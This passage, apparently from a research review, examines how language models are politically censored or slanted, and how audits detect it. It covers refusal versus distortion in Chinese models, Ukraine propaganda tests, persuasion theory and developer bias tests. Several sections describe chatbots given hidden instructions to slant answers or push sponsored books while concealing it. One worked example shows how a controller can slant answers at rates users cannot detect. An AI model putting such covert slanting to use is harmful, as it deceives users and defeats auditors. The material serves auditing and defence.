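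Part of the reason may be that the old answers were so short. A description of two or three sentences has little room for the Party's view of Tibet. Newer versions write about four times as much, and they may also recognise more of the photographs. A model has to recognise a camp in Xinjiang before it can call it a training centre. Yang and colleagues think a change in post-training is more likely, because refusals fell and framing rose while the models improved in general. Both explanations could be true, but comparing the four versions only on questions that name the subject would help to separate them, because recognition would then matter much less.

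The trend rests on only four versions, and even a perfect upward trend across four has a one in 12 chance of arising at random by the usual test. The versions also differ in size, from seven to nine billion parameters, and the newest has a different architecture, which may be why its refusals went back up. The researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that Qwen3.5 does by default, so people who run it normally may get different answers. Still, both judges found that framing rose at least fivefold, and repeating the questions changed the rates very little. The rise in these four models is real, but its cause is unknown, and so is whether other companies' models have changed in the same way. A cap on refusals like the one in the Chinese test standards would push developers in this direction, but the audit doesn't show that it did.

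The large chat services also may not behave like these small models. But small models still matter because developers build products on them, and someone using a product built on Qwen may not know it. By the time of the study, people had downloaded Qwen3.5-9B about 18 million times from Hugging Face, although downloads don't measure the number of users.

### Slant in answers about everyday subjects

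A user who asks about Tibet can tell that the subject is disputed. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, tested models on questions that don't give the user that warning. The researchers, most of them at Taiwan AI Labs, took 1,200 news stories in Chinese and had a model turn each into a general question without names, places or dates. For example, a story about a factory that lays off 500 workers would become a question about the social effects of corporate downsizing. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese and English, which produced 7,200 answers.

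DeepSeek's answers contained Chinese state propaganda much more often than OpenAI's. The rate was highest in simplified Chinese, lower in traditional Chinese and close to zero in English, so someone who tried DeepSeek only in English might reasonably have concluded there was no problem. The propaganda also appeared in answers about culture and daily life.

GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 to 3 on five scales: agreement with official narratives, choice of information, emotional language, handling of dissent and use of slogans. An answer counted as propaganda if it scored at least 1 on any scale. With a threshold this low, an answer about layoffs that closed with a stock phrase about social harmony might have qualified, though such a phrase probably does little damage. Comparisons between models and languages are more informative than the totals because the same threshold applied to every answer.

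### Russian claims about Ukraine in four related models

*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether a model made for Ukrainians would resist Russian propaganda and a model made for Russians would repeat it, as one might expect if Chinese models lean towards Beijing. It found almost the reverse. The study used Google's Gemma 3 and three models that other developers had made by training it further: Lapa, for Ukrainian users; Saiga, for Russian users; and MamayLM, which the Bulgarian institute INSAIT built for Ukraine. Because all four share a base, differences between them should come from the added training.

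The researchers wrote ten pairs of opposing statements. In each pair, one statement matched the documented record and the other matched a Russian claim, such as that Ukrainians and Russians are one people or that the massacre at Bucha did not happen. They asked each model to divide 100% between the two statements, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. In one version of the prompt they asked for a ranked analysis of the arguments, and in a shorter version they asked for a quick summary.

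When asked in Russian for the full analysis, Saiga put an average of 78% of the probability on the documented position, Gemma put 70% and Lapa put 50.5%. On six of the ten questions, Lapa put more than half of the probability on the Russian claim. The gap was widest on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime, where Saiga gave the documented position 95% and Lapa gave it 30%.

Both models listed much the same facts on that question, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far-right parties. But Saiga's answer labelled the Russian arguments "propaganda and misinformation" and discounted them, while Lapa's presented them as historical arguments of equal standing. Both answers could pass a check of their individual facts, yet they would give a reader quite different ideas about Ukraine. Treating both sides equally can therefore distort an answer as much as treating them unequally, if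 one side's claims are much weaker.

Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's training text included Russian-language journalism and scholarship that rebut these claims, while Lapa's consisted mostly of Ukrainian literature and everyday language. In Russian, Lapa would then rely on whatever Gemma had learned from the Russian web. This is a guess, but a sensible one. If it is right, Lapa's developers unintentionally produced a model that was weak at rebutting Russian propaganda.

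The general claim that cultural training backfires is weaker than it looks, because only Lapa's result supports it. MamayLM was also made for Ukraine, and its average in the same test was 77.5%, almost the same as Saiga's.

The percentages are also unreliable. When asked in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence for this was "significantly stronger" but then gave it 35%. With the shorter prompt, it gave 75%. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot to split 100% between two statements, and ten questions about one war are a small sample. The most encouraging result is that all four models gave at least 60% to the documented account of Bucha in every language and with every prompt. Further training may be less able to shift the answer where investigators have published extensive evidence.

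### Why a ruler might prefer distortion

An actor who controls a model and wants to hide a failure can make it refuse to answer or make it mislead people. Political scientists have studied the same choice in newspapers and television. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that many authoritarian rulers now depend less on fear than on a good reputation. Among dictators who took power in the 1980s and lasted at least five years, 62% oversaw more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The newer kind of ruler, such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru or Viktor Orbán in Hungary, tries to convince the public that the government is competent.

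In Guriev and Treisman's theory, a small, educated elite can observe a ruler's competence directly but ordinary citizens can't, so the ruler has to stop the elite from telling everyone else what they know. Open censorship does this poorly, because rulers who want to look competent would be "exposing their need to hide the truth". The Nazis burned books in public squares so that people would see it and be afraid, but these rulers hide their control of the media. Fujimori's government bribed television stations, Orbán's government withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until allies could take them over, and Lee Kuan Yew influenced Singapore's newspapers through their shareholders and boards.

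Surveys support part of this. Guriev and Treisman used Gallup polls from more than 120 countries to compare how people with and without higher education rated the freedom of their media. In countries with a free press, the two groups agreed. Where the press was least free, the less educated were almost eight percentage points more likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. This is consistent with a public that doesn't notice the censorship, but the gap is not huge, and less educated people may also be warier of criticising the government to an interviewer.

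A chatbot's refusal is visible to everyone who asks, as a book burning is to onlookers, but a slanted answer is harder to notice, like biased coverage from a bribed television station. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, describes manipulation of information as a "low-cost alternative" to repression, and a language model probably lowers the cost further. Fujimori's intelligence chief had to bribe each station, sometimes with a million dollars or more, and each payment created a witness, whereas a developer can slant a model's answers by changing one set of instructions.

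The theory also suggests where each form of distortion would be useful. A ruler can't easily fabricate good news about jobs for people who have just lost theirs. Guriev and Treisman note that the Kremlin has responded to bad economic news with deflection, blaming foreign enemies instead of censoring the news. *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?* (2020) cites a related argument by the political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal, that autocrats are more likely to manipulate information that citizens can't check against an outside source. Few people in Shanghai have seen the inside of a camp in Xinjiang, so substitution is safe on that subject, and it was the most common form of distortion in Yang and colleagues' audit. The audit covered few subjects that users could check from their own experience, so it doesn't test whether deflection is the most common form on those subjects.

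China fits the theory awkwardly. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) notes that scholars sometimes leave it out of this group because it has no elections and still relies on repression. The Chinese government readily blocks content in the open, but it also uses quieter methods. Guriev and Treisman cite Margaret Roberts, who found that people look for ways around an outright block on a website, but not when the site is just slow or awkward to reach.

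### How slant can work on people who know about it

A well-known result in economics suggests that manipulation can work even when its target knows about it, so Guriev and Treisman may be too optimistic in assuming that it fails if the public detects it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation cleverly, the prosecutor can get convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

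The same numbers can be applied to a government that controls a chatbot. Suppose the government has run 100 programmes, of which 30 worked and 70 failed. Citizens know these totals but not which programmes worked, and they support a programme only if they think the chance it worked is at least 50%. They ask the chatbot about each programme. The government sets the policy for how the chatbot answers, and citizens know what that policy is.

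| Policy for the chatbot's answers | Programmes that citizens support |
|---|---|
| Refuse every question | 0 |
| Answer honestly | 30 |
| Praise the successes and refuse to discuss the failures | 30 |
| Praise every programme | 0 |
| Praise the 30 successes and 30 of the failures, and admit the other 40 | 60 |

If the chatbot refuses every question, citizens know only that 30% of programmes work, which isn't enough for them to support any. Praising every programme fails for the same reason, because the praise carries no information. Refusing only the questions about failures gains nothing over honesty, since citizens can work out that a refusal means the programme fails. Under the last policy, the chatbot praises 60 programmes, half of which deserve it. A citizen who hears praise can't tell whether it is true, but puts the programme's chance of success at exactly 50% and so supports it.

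If *p* is the share of programmes that worked and *t* is the confidence that citizens require, with *p* below *t*, the government can win support for up to a share *p*/*t* of its programmes. Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. To reach that share, it must praise a failed programme with probability *p*(1 − *t*)/[*t*(1 − *p*)], which is 3/7, or 30 of the 70 failures. If it praised any more failures, citizens' confidence after hearing praise would fall below *t*, and they would support none of the programmes. More demanding citizens would get more honest answers. If they required 75% confidence, the government could win support for only 40 programmes and could praise only ten failures.

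The slant works because most of what the chatbot tells people is true. In this example, 70 of the 100 answers are accurate, including all those that report a government failure. A government that understood this would want its chatbot to criticise it fairly often.

### What the example assumes

The strongest assumption is that the government commits to a policy in advance and sticks to it, even when it would rather praise one more failure. If citizens thought it would cheat whenever that helped, they would ignore all its praise. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where commitment is realistic, such as drug trials that companies have to register before they start. A trained model's parameters are the same for every user, and a developer that has published them can't quietly alter the copies people already have. A system prompt offers no such assurance, because the developer can change it quietly,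 as happened with Grok.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its example, a central bank issues a report that usually follows set rules, but with some probability the country's leader dictates it, and readers can't tell which has happened. With the numbers above, if the chance of interference is at most three in seven, the government can win support for 60% of its programmes, on average, by making the rules less slanted. If the chance is higher, praise in the report persuades nobody, even if the rules require complete honesty. Governments and developers that want to be believed therefore have some reason to make interference look difficult.

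Citizens in the example also know the chatbot's policy and reason perfectly from it. Real users usually don't know the policy, which gives a manipulator an advantage. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't do better than their result in any other game of communication with such rational listeners. But people who took every answer as honest would support all 100 programmes if the chatbot praised them all. The example is best read as showing how much slant can achieve in conditions unfavourable to the manipulator, so publishing the system prompt or putting a warning label on the chatbot wouldn't necessarily remove the effect.

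If citizens could find out from another source, such as a newspaper, which programmes had failed, they would have no use for the chatbot's praise. The 60% figure applies to a government whose chatbot is citizens' only source of this information. Censorship and manipulation can therefore work together as well as serve as alternatives, because blocking the newspaper makes the slanted answers valuable to the government.

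The example also has only one kind of citizen, with one threshold. *Social Media and Democracy* (2022) extends the idea to an electorate that hears from a social media platform. It starts from Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which implies that if every voter has independent information that is right 55% of the time, a majority vote in a large electorate will almost certainly choose the better option. A platform that designs its messages well can overturn this result, even though each voter starts with some useful information and responds rationally to those messages.

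### When refusing is still the better choice

A controlling actor sometimes has reason to refuse rather than distort. A refusal takes little skill to produce, and it can't contain an embarrassing sentence, which matters to a company that answers to a regulator. A visible refusal may also serve a government that wants people to be nervous about asking.

A distorted answer still gives people information, which a refusal mostly avoids. Someone who has never heard of Sitong Bridge and reads that the authorities lawfully removed illegal propaganda from it learns that somebody protested there. A government would probably do better to keep a little-known event out of the training text altogether. Endorsement and deflection make more sense for events that everybody has heard of, such as a recession or a war.

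Customers, however, discourage refusals, because a chatbot that refuses too often is irritating and people will switch to another if they can. A company that has to satisfy both a censor and its customers has good reason to want answers that are long, helpful and harmless to the government. It may get them without deciding to deceive anybody, because if it rewards answers that reviewers don't flag and users don't complain about, it also rewards fluent half-truths.

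## Why distortion is harder to detect than refusal

A user can catch a controlled model by noticing something wrong with a single answer, or an auditor can by showing that the model leans one way across many answers. Distortion is usually harder than refusal for either of them to detect, although some kinds of censorship leave even less evidence.

### What a user can learn from one answer

To illustrate how much a user can learn from a single refusal, suppose the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the developer restricts a topic, and that the model refuses 36% of questions on restricted topics and 1% of questions on other topics. DeepSeek refused 36% of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, and 1% is within the range of refusal rates for the American models they tested.

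Of 1,000 such questions, 100 would concern restricted topics and lead to 36 refusals. The other 900 would lead to nine refusals. Restricted topics would therefore account for 36 of the 45 refusals, or 80%, so a single refusal should raise the user's belief that the topic is restricted from 10% to 80%.

A full answer barely changes the user's initial 10% belief that a topic is restricted. If the developer restricts topics only by refusing, 64 of the 955 full answers would concern restricted topics, so an answer should lower that belief to about 7%. If the developer instead slants the answers, and refuses no more often on restricted topics than on others, the belief should stay at 10%. A user who expects censorship to take the form of refusals will therefore treat a slanted answer as weak evidence that the topic is unrestricted.

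Recognising slant would help a user tell that a topic is restricted, but less than a refusal does. Yang and colleagues found state-aligned framing in 7.1% of English answers from Chinese models and 1.6% of those from Western models. If those were the rates for restricted and unrestricted topics, a user who always recognised such framing and saw it in an answer would raise their estimate that the topic is restricted from 10% to about 33%.

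The jump to 80% depends on refusals being rare on unrestricted topics. Most models, whoever controls them, refuse to explain how to make explosives, so a refusal on that subject is poor evidence of political control.

### The missing comparison

People expect a chatbot to answer, so a refusal stands out. To recognise a slanted answer, a user would need to know what the model would have written otherwise. Researchers can find out by giving some people an unaltered version of the model, but an ordinary user sees only one version. Users who already know the subject can check the answer themselves, but they have the least need to ask. Pan and Xu point out that politically informed people may ask sensitive questions mainly to test the system, while others ask because they want the facts.

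Even an expert may find nothing to object to in a single slanted answer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) list 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as adding caveats to only one side's claims or blaming one side's harms on individuals and the other side's on its beliefs. They consider each technique defensible by itself and think the overall bias can be detected only across many answers.

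In one example, GPT-5.5 responded to a request to criticise Christianity with ten numbered criticisms, from colonialism to sexual shame. Given a matching request about Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack", then offered a shorter critique aimed mostly at particular laws, governments and extremist movements. A reader who saw only the second answer might find it careful and fair, because the difference in treatment is obvious only when the two answers are compared.

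The comparison still doesn't settle whether the model is biased, because someone has to judge whether the two subjects deserve the same treatment. Some could argue that a chatbot used mostly in countries with a Muslim minority should take more care over attacks on Islam. Others would call that bias. The example also doesn't show that OpenAI intended the difference.

### Do users notice a slanted assistant?

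Several experiments have given people a slanted assistant without telling them. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person discussed unfamiliar political topics and a city budget with GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Only 54% of those given a liberal or conservative version later said it was probably or definitely biased. Guessing would produce a similar figure, and some people would call any chatbot biased.

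The chatbot's choice of emphasis may explain why so many people missed the bias. In the budget task, the partisan and neutral versions used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but stressed different considerations. For example, the conservative version talked more about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one talked more about equity and vulnerable residents, all of which a mayor might reasonably consider.

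People noticed even less in a shopping experiment. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot, and secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot was told to push these books, 22.3% of its users reported noticing any bias, compared with 14.6% when it was also told to hide what it was doing.

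Most people who noticed bias could also say which books the chatbot had promoted, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all. Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately people identified the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average was 17.9% for ordinary persuasion and 9.5% for hidden persuasion. It reached only 35.1% when users saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels, though some of them may not have considered openly labelled promotion to be bias. People may also be less watchful when choosing a novel than when reading about an election.

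Users have even less reason to suspect a writing assistant, because it introduces the slant while helping them write their own sentences. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty, with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that most participants who saw the biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and that most denied the assistant had influenced their arguments.

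*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar result for gender bias in student writing. Students with a biased assistant were almost four times as likely as those with a neutral one to recommend an occupation that fit a gender stereotype. But they rated the AI's influence on their recommendations at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the 3.71 in a comparison group. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the students noticed the extra influence.

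All these experiments were short, and most took place in artificial settings. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day for a year has more chances to notice a pattern, but also more time to get used to it.

### Does a warning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether warning people to look for slant helps. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither approach reduced the change in their attitudes. Fisher and colleagues likewise found that people who recognised the chatbot's bias moved about as far towards its views as people who didn't, although the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who recognised the bias.

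*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) tested more directly whether people accept distortions because they don't know about them. Writers had objected to many of the ways AI changed the impression their text gave, but still endorsed the text. The researchers then warned some writers about specific distortions, for example that AI tends to make political opinions look more extreme. The warnings did not reliably change how often writers edited the AI's paragraphs (23.1% without a warning) or preferred them to their own (57.8%). Some people apparently accept a distortion they know about because they like the clearer prose.

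A warning did work in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic views that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when they had first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. Perhaps naming a party gives people a clearer reason to discount what they read than a general notice about bias does.

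But this warning didn't help anyone detect a distortion. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and argue for the economists' consensus, so the warning made people more resistant to arguments that were probably sound. People who distrust every chatbot are harder to inform as well as to manipulate. A government that wants people to ignore a foreign chatbot could use the same warning.

### Innocent explanations

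Even when a user finds a false statement in an answer, it may be a mistake. Chatbots invent court cases and book titles that no government cares about, so a false statement about a dissident doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

Looking at many answers can rule out random error as the cause of a slant, because random mistakes should help a government about as often as they hurt it. But the training text can also produce a consistent slant, and that is harder to rule out.

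Refusals can also have innocent explanations, such as safety rules and legal caution. But a model seldom learns to refuse from web pages alone, because few of them contain refusals to discuss a question. A refusal is therefore usually the result of something the developer did, even if the motive is unclear. A slanted answer may not be, so a developer accused of manipulation can blame the web or a random error, and outsiders without access to the training process will struggle to disprove that explanation.

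### Private answers

Liu and colleagues observe that researchers can find and count posts that a social media platform has deleted, but only the user who gets a chatbot's refusal sees it. Slanted answers are also private, which makes both kinds of control hard to detect. Slant is harder to detect because users can easily report a refusal for others to check, but they won't report a slanted answer if they don't notice the slant. If a model refuses a question 36% of the time, and three other people each try it once, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them will also get a refusal.

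Everyone who buys the same edition of a newspaper reads the same article, and libraries keep copies that a historian can compare with other papers decades later. A chatbot writes a new answer each time. Two users who ask the same question may get different wording and emphasis, but they can't tell from two answers whether the difference is political or accidental. The company that runs the chatbot may hold logs of millions of conversations, which would make the comparison much easier. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such systems is hard without access to these logs and to the system's objectives.

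### Filters and experts

Software can find most refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I cannot discuss". When Yang and colleagues tried this on their 21,708 answers, the filter caught 73% of the explicit refusals but only 4.6% of the answers with state-aligned framing. Three detectors based on wording and length, used together, still missed more than 80% of the framing, and substitution was the hardest form to catch.

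The comparison is a little unfair, because a filter that looks for apologies will miss a confident description of a parade. A list of official phrases, such as "vocational training" for the camps in Xinjiang, would probably catch more. But somebody would have to write a new list for each subject and language, and an accurate answer may quote the same phrase to reject it.

People also find framing much harder to judge than refusal. Three experts, all native Chinese speakers, labelled a sample of 200 answers from the audit. The table shows how often two of them gave the same label, along with a score that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

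| What the experts judged | Same label | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused | 97.3% | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer had state-aligned framing | 65.0% | 0.39 |

The experts had a list of facts that each answer should contain, and guidance that suggested asking whether official state media would need to edit the answer. Two of them still disagreed about one answer in three. An ordinary user has no list and isn't looking for propaganda. The experts did agree more than chance would predict, which suggests that framing is real. But their agreement score was low enough that a developer can dispute many individual findings and have a reasonable expert on its side.

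### How many answers an auditor needs

Auditors can make up for uncertainty about single answers by collecting many of them. How many they need depends mainly on the size of the difference they are looking for. Suppose an auditor compares two models, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the two models refuse or slant their answers at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of answers needed from each model is

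*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the chosen risks. If the auditor gives each answer a numerical score instead, such as how favourable it is to a government, the formula becomes *n* = 2 × 7.85/*d*². Here *d* is the difference between the models' average scores, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the scores vary.

| Difference between the two models | Answers needed from each |
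|---|---|
| Refusal rates of 36% and 1% | about 16 |
| State-aligned framing rates of 7.1% and 1.6% | about 212 |
| Average scores a tenth of a standard deviation apart | about 1,570 |

One person could do the first comparison in an afternoon, although the formula is rough for such small samples and a stricter test would need about 20 answers. In the last row, a random answer from the slanted model would score higher than one from the other model only about 53% of the time, so no single user could notice the slant. Halving the slant again would quadruple the number of answers needed, to more than 6,000 per model.

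Unreliable labels increase the number of answers needed to tell models apart. In the sample of 200, the main judge model found only 44% of the answers that most of the human experts considered state-aligned. If it missed the same share for every model, the true rates behind the table's second row would be about 16% and 3.6%, and a perfect judge could tell the models apart with fewer than 90 answers from each. These estimates are rough because the judge seems to have missed a larger share from the Western models.

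The formulas also assume that each answer is independent evidence. Asking one question 212 times would show how the model answers that question but reveal little about how it treats the subject in general. If the question contains a phrase that triggers an official reply, all 212 answers may share the same slant.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly answers to the same question resemble each other. Suppose an auditor asks ten questions 21 times each, and *ρ* is 0.5. The 210 answers provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues grouped their 21,708 answers by the 298 original and altered images used to produce them when calculating the uncertainty in their main results. An auditor with a fixed budget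 usually learns more from new questions than from repeated ones.

### Hidden censorship and clumsy manipulation

A developer can also censor a model without causing refusals or distortions, by removing an event from the training text. If someone asks about recent protests in Beijing, a model that was never trained on text about the Sitong Bridge protest will describe others. This kind of omission can be harder to detect than distortion, because a distorted answer contains a claim that someone could check. A person who already knows about the protest can ask about it by name, but if the model gives no information about it, the reason might only be that the model is small or its training data is old.

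Refusals can also be less obvious than older forms of censorship. Pan and Xu note that a chatbot usually gives some reply, such as an apology or a reason for not answering, whereas someone who tries to open a blocked website gets nothing. A user may believe a polite remark about an AI assistant's limits and not suspect censorship.

Manipulation can be very easy to spot. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Users and journalists exposed it within days. The claims were off the subject, so nobody needed an undistorted answer for comparison, and Grok was replying publicly on X, so thousands of people could see the same posts.

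A more careful manipulator would avoid these mistakes but influence fewer people. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue subtly against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. The chatbot could raise the idea only where it fitted naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. A second model checked for insertions that seemed forced, and the platform removed any in a reply's closing paragraph before the user saw them. After five weeks, only a third of the users had encountered the subject.

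Salvi and colleagues also found that hiding the manipulation made it less effective. When the chatbot in their bookshop pushed sponsored books without hiding its intent, 61.2% of users chose one. When it was told to be subtle, 40.7% did, still about twice the 20% expected by chance. Subtlety roughly halved the chatbot's effect on sales of those books, and about one user in seven still noticed some bias.

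## How audits measure distortion, and what they can prove

To find slant, an auditor needs something to compare a model's answers with. The choice of comparison largely decides what the audit can prove.

| Comparison | What the auditor does | What can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Other models or languages | puts the same question to several models, or to one model in several languages | a slant that all the answers share |
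| The opposing side | asks the same thing about two political counterparts | real differences between the two |
| Earlier answers | repeats general questions and tests whether the answers have changed | harmless updates, or a slant present from the start |
| Documented facts | lists what a faithful answer should contain and scores each answer against the list | errors or bias in the list |

Most of the audits described so far compare models or languages. The auditor keeps the wording of the questions fixed, collects many answers, and has people or a judge model score them without being told where each came from. This works at a large scale, as in Greene and Shapiro's audit of nearly 90,000 answers about Ukraine. But if a Chinese and an American model disagree about Taiwan, the comparison alone can't show which is slanted, or whether both are.

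A list of facts provides a baseline that doesn't depend on other models. For the Sitong Bridge photograph, Yang and colleagues listed the banners demanding political change, the smoke and the timing just before the Party congress. The judge model received this list along with the picture, the question and the answer. When it found state-aligned framing, it had to quote the offending words exactly so that anyone could check its decision. This method suits well-documented events but is much less useful for questions such as whether a tax is fair. Someone also still has to decide which facts matter.

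### Matched questions about opposing sides

Phan and colleagues compared models' answers about 50 pairs of counterparts from American and Western politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to explain how good, how bad, how right and how wrong each counterpart is, and worded each question five ways, which produced 1,000 pairs of answers per model.

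GPT-5.5 scored the answers in two ways. For "sentiment consistency", it compared the two answers in each pair and rated the difference as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. It based these ratings on the list of 38 techniques, which fall into seven categories: selection of information, framing and emphasis, word choice, blame and credit, choice of sources, deflection, and double standards of proof. For "helpfulness consistency", it graded each answer separately as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful.

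A good model needs high scores on both measures, because a model can do well on either one for bad reasons. It can treat both sides alike by hedging everything, which helps nobody, or be helpful by arguing eagerly for whatever the user suggests, which may slant every answer.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
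| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, before extra training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, after extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

These scores are easy to misread. Sentiment consistency doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that favoured the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half could score as badly as one that always favoured the left. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, doesn't compare the two sides. A model that helped only the left would score 50%, the same as one that gave both sides partial help.

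The wording of the request also strongly affects the score. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71% for sentiment consistency when asked to argue a position, but 18% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad something is. Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judge models for every model in the table except Grok 4.1 Fast. The retrained Qwen always had the highest average and the original Qwen the lowest, but the order of the six models in between changed, so small differences in the table mean little. GPT-5.5 narrowly led those six when it was the judge, while DeepSeek V4 Pro led them when the judge was DeepSeek or Gemini.

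The last two rows show the effect of training on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and a judge model rewarded Qwen for direct, useful answers. The other half were simply "Tell me about" followed by a disputed topic. For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two sample answers, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Qwen's answer got 4 points if it fell midway between the samples, 2 if it leaned somewhat to one side and 1 if it leaned strongly. The training multiplied these points by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless answer got nothing.

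Reducing this kind of slant evidently takes few resources, at least in a small model. Adding it would presumably take just as few, since a developer could give the highest scores to answers that resemble one of the slanted samples.

### Is equal treatment the right standard?

Equal treatment is a sensible standard when two sides disagree about values, or when the evidence for each is about equally good, but some of the 50 pairs meet neither condition. One pairs systemic racism, a claim about how society works, with rugged individualism, an attitude to life. Another pairs the left-wing commentator Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes. A model that criticised one of them more harshly might be biased, or it might be accurately describing what each has said.

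Phan and colleagues' list of techniques includes false balance, or giving equal weight to unequal arguments, so a judge that follows the list should count some equal treatment as bias. In Kamińska and Klynina's test on Ukraine, for example, the model Lapa was more even-handed than Saiga about Russian claims but less accurate.

The training has the same weakness, because the midpoint between a true account and a false one is partly false. Phan and colleagues say that their method changes only the model's positions on issues that divide left and right, and leaves consensus positions alone. That should work if both sample answers state the consensus, but a slanted answer may not state it. They also tested how the retrained model valued the lives of different groups, whether it helped both political sides and which policies it preferred. None of these tests would show whether its answers had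 become less accurate.

A better approach is to apply the same rules to both sides, even if that makes one side look worse. The model should hold a claim that helps the left to the same standard of proof as one that helps the right. An auditor can test this by changing only the names in a prompt, much as Liu and colleagues set identical requests in China, a democracy and an invented place. For example, the auditor could describe the same fictional scandal twice, once with a Democratic senator and once with a Republican. A consistent difference between the answers would be hard to defend.

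### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Bias appeared mainly in answers to charged questions, especially liberal ones.

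OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers is higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests to argue for Democratic and for Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers in each pair were similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet's grades 92% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two models' grades differed most on answers from Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed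 a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Four of the models in Anthropic's test also appear in Phan and colleagues' results:

| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic) | Sentiment consistency (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness consistency (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
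| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 42.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 ranks last of the four models in Anthropic's test and first on both of Phan and colleagues' scores. Differences in set-up explain some of this. Anthropic tested Claude and Grok with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. A judge model may also prefer answers in its own family's style, and Claude judged one test and GPT-5.5 judged the other. The main reason is probably that the tests measure different things. Two essays can be equally thorough, which is enough for Anthropic's test, and still differ in their caveats and choice of verbs.

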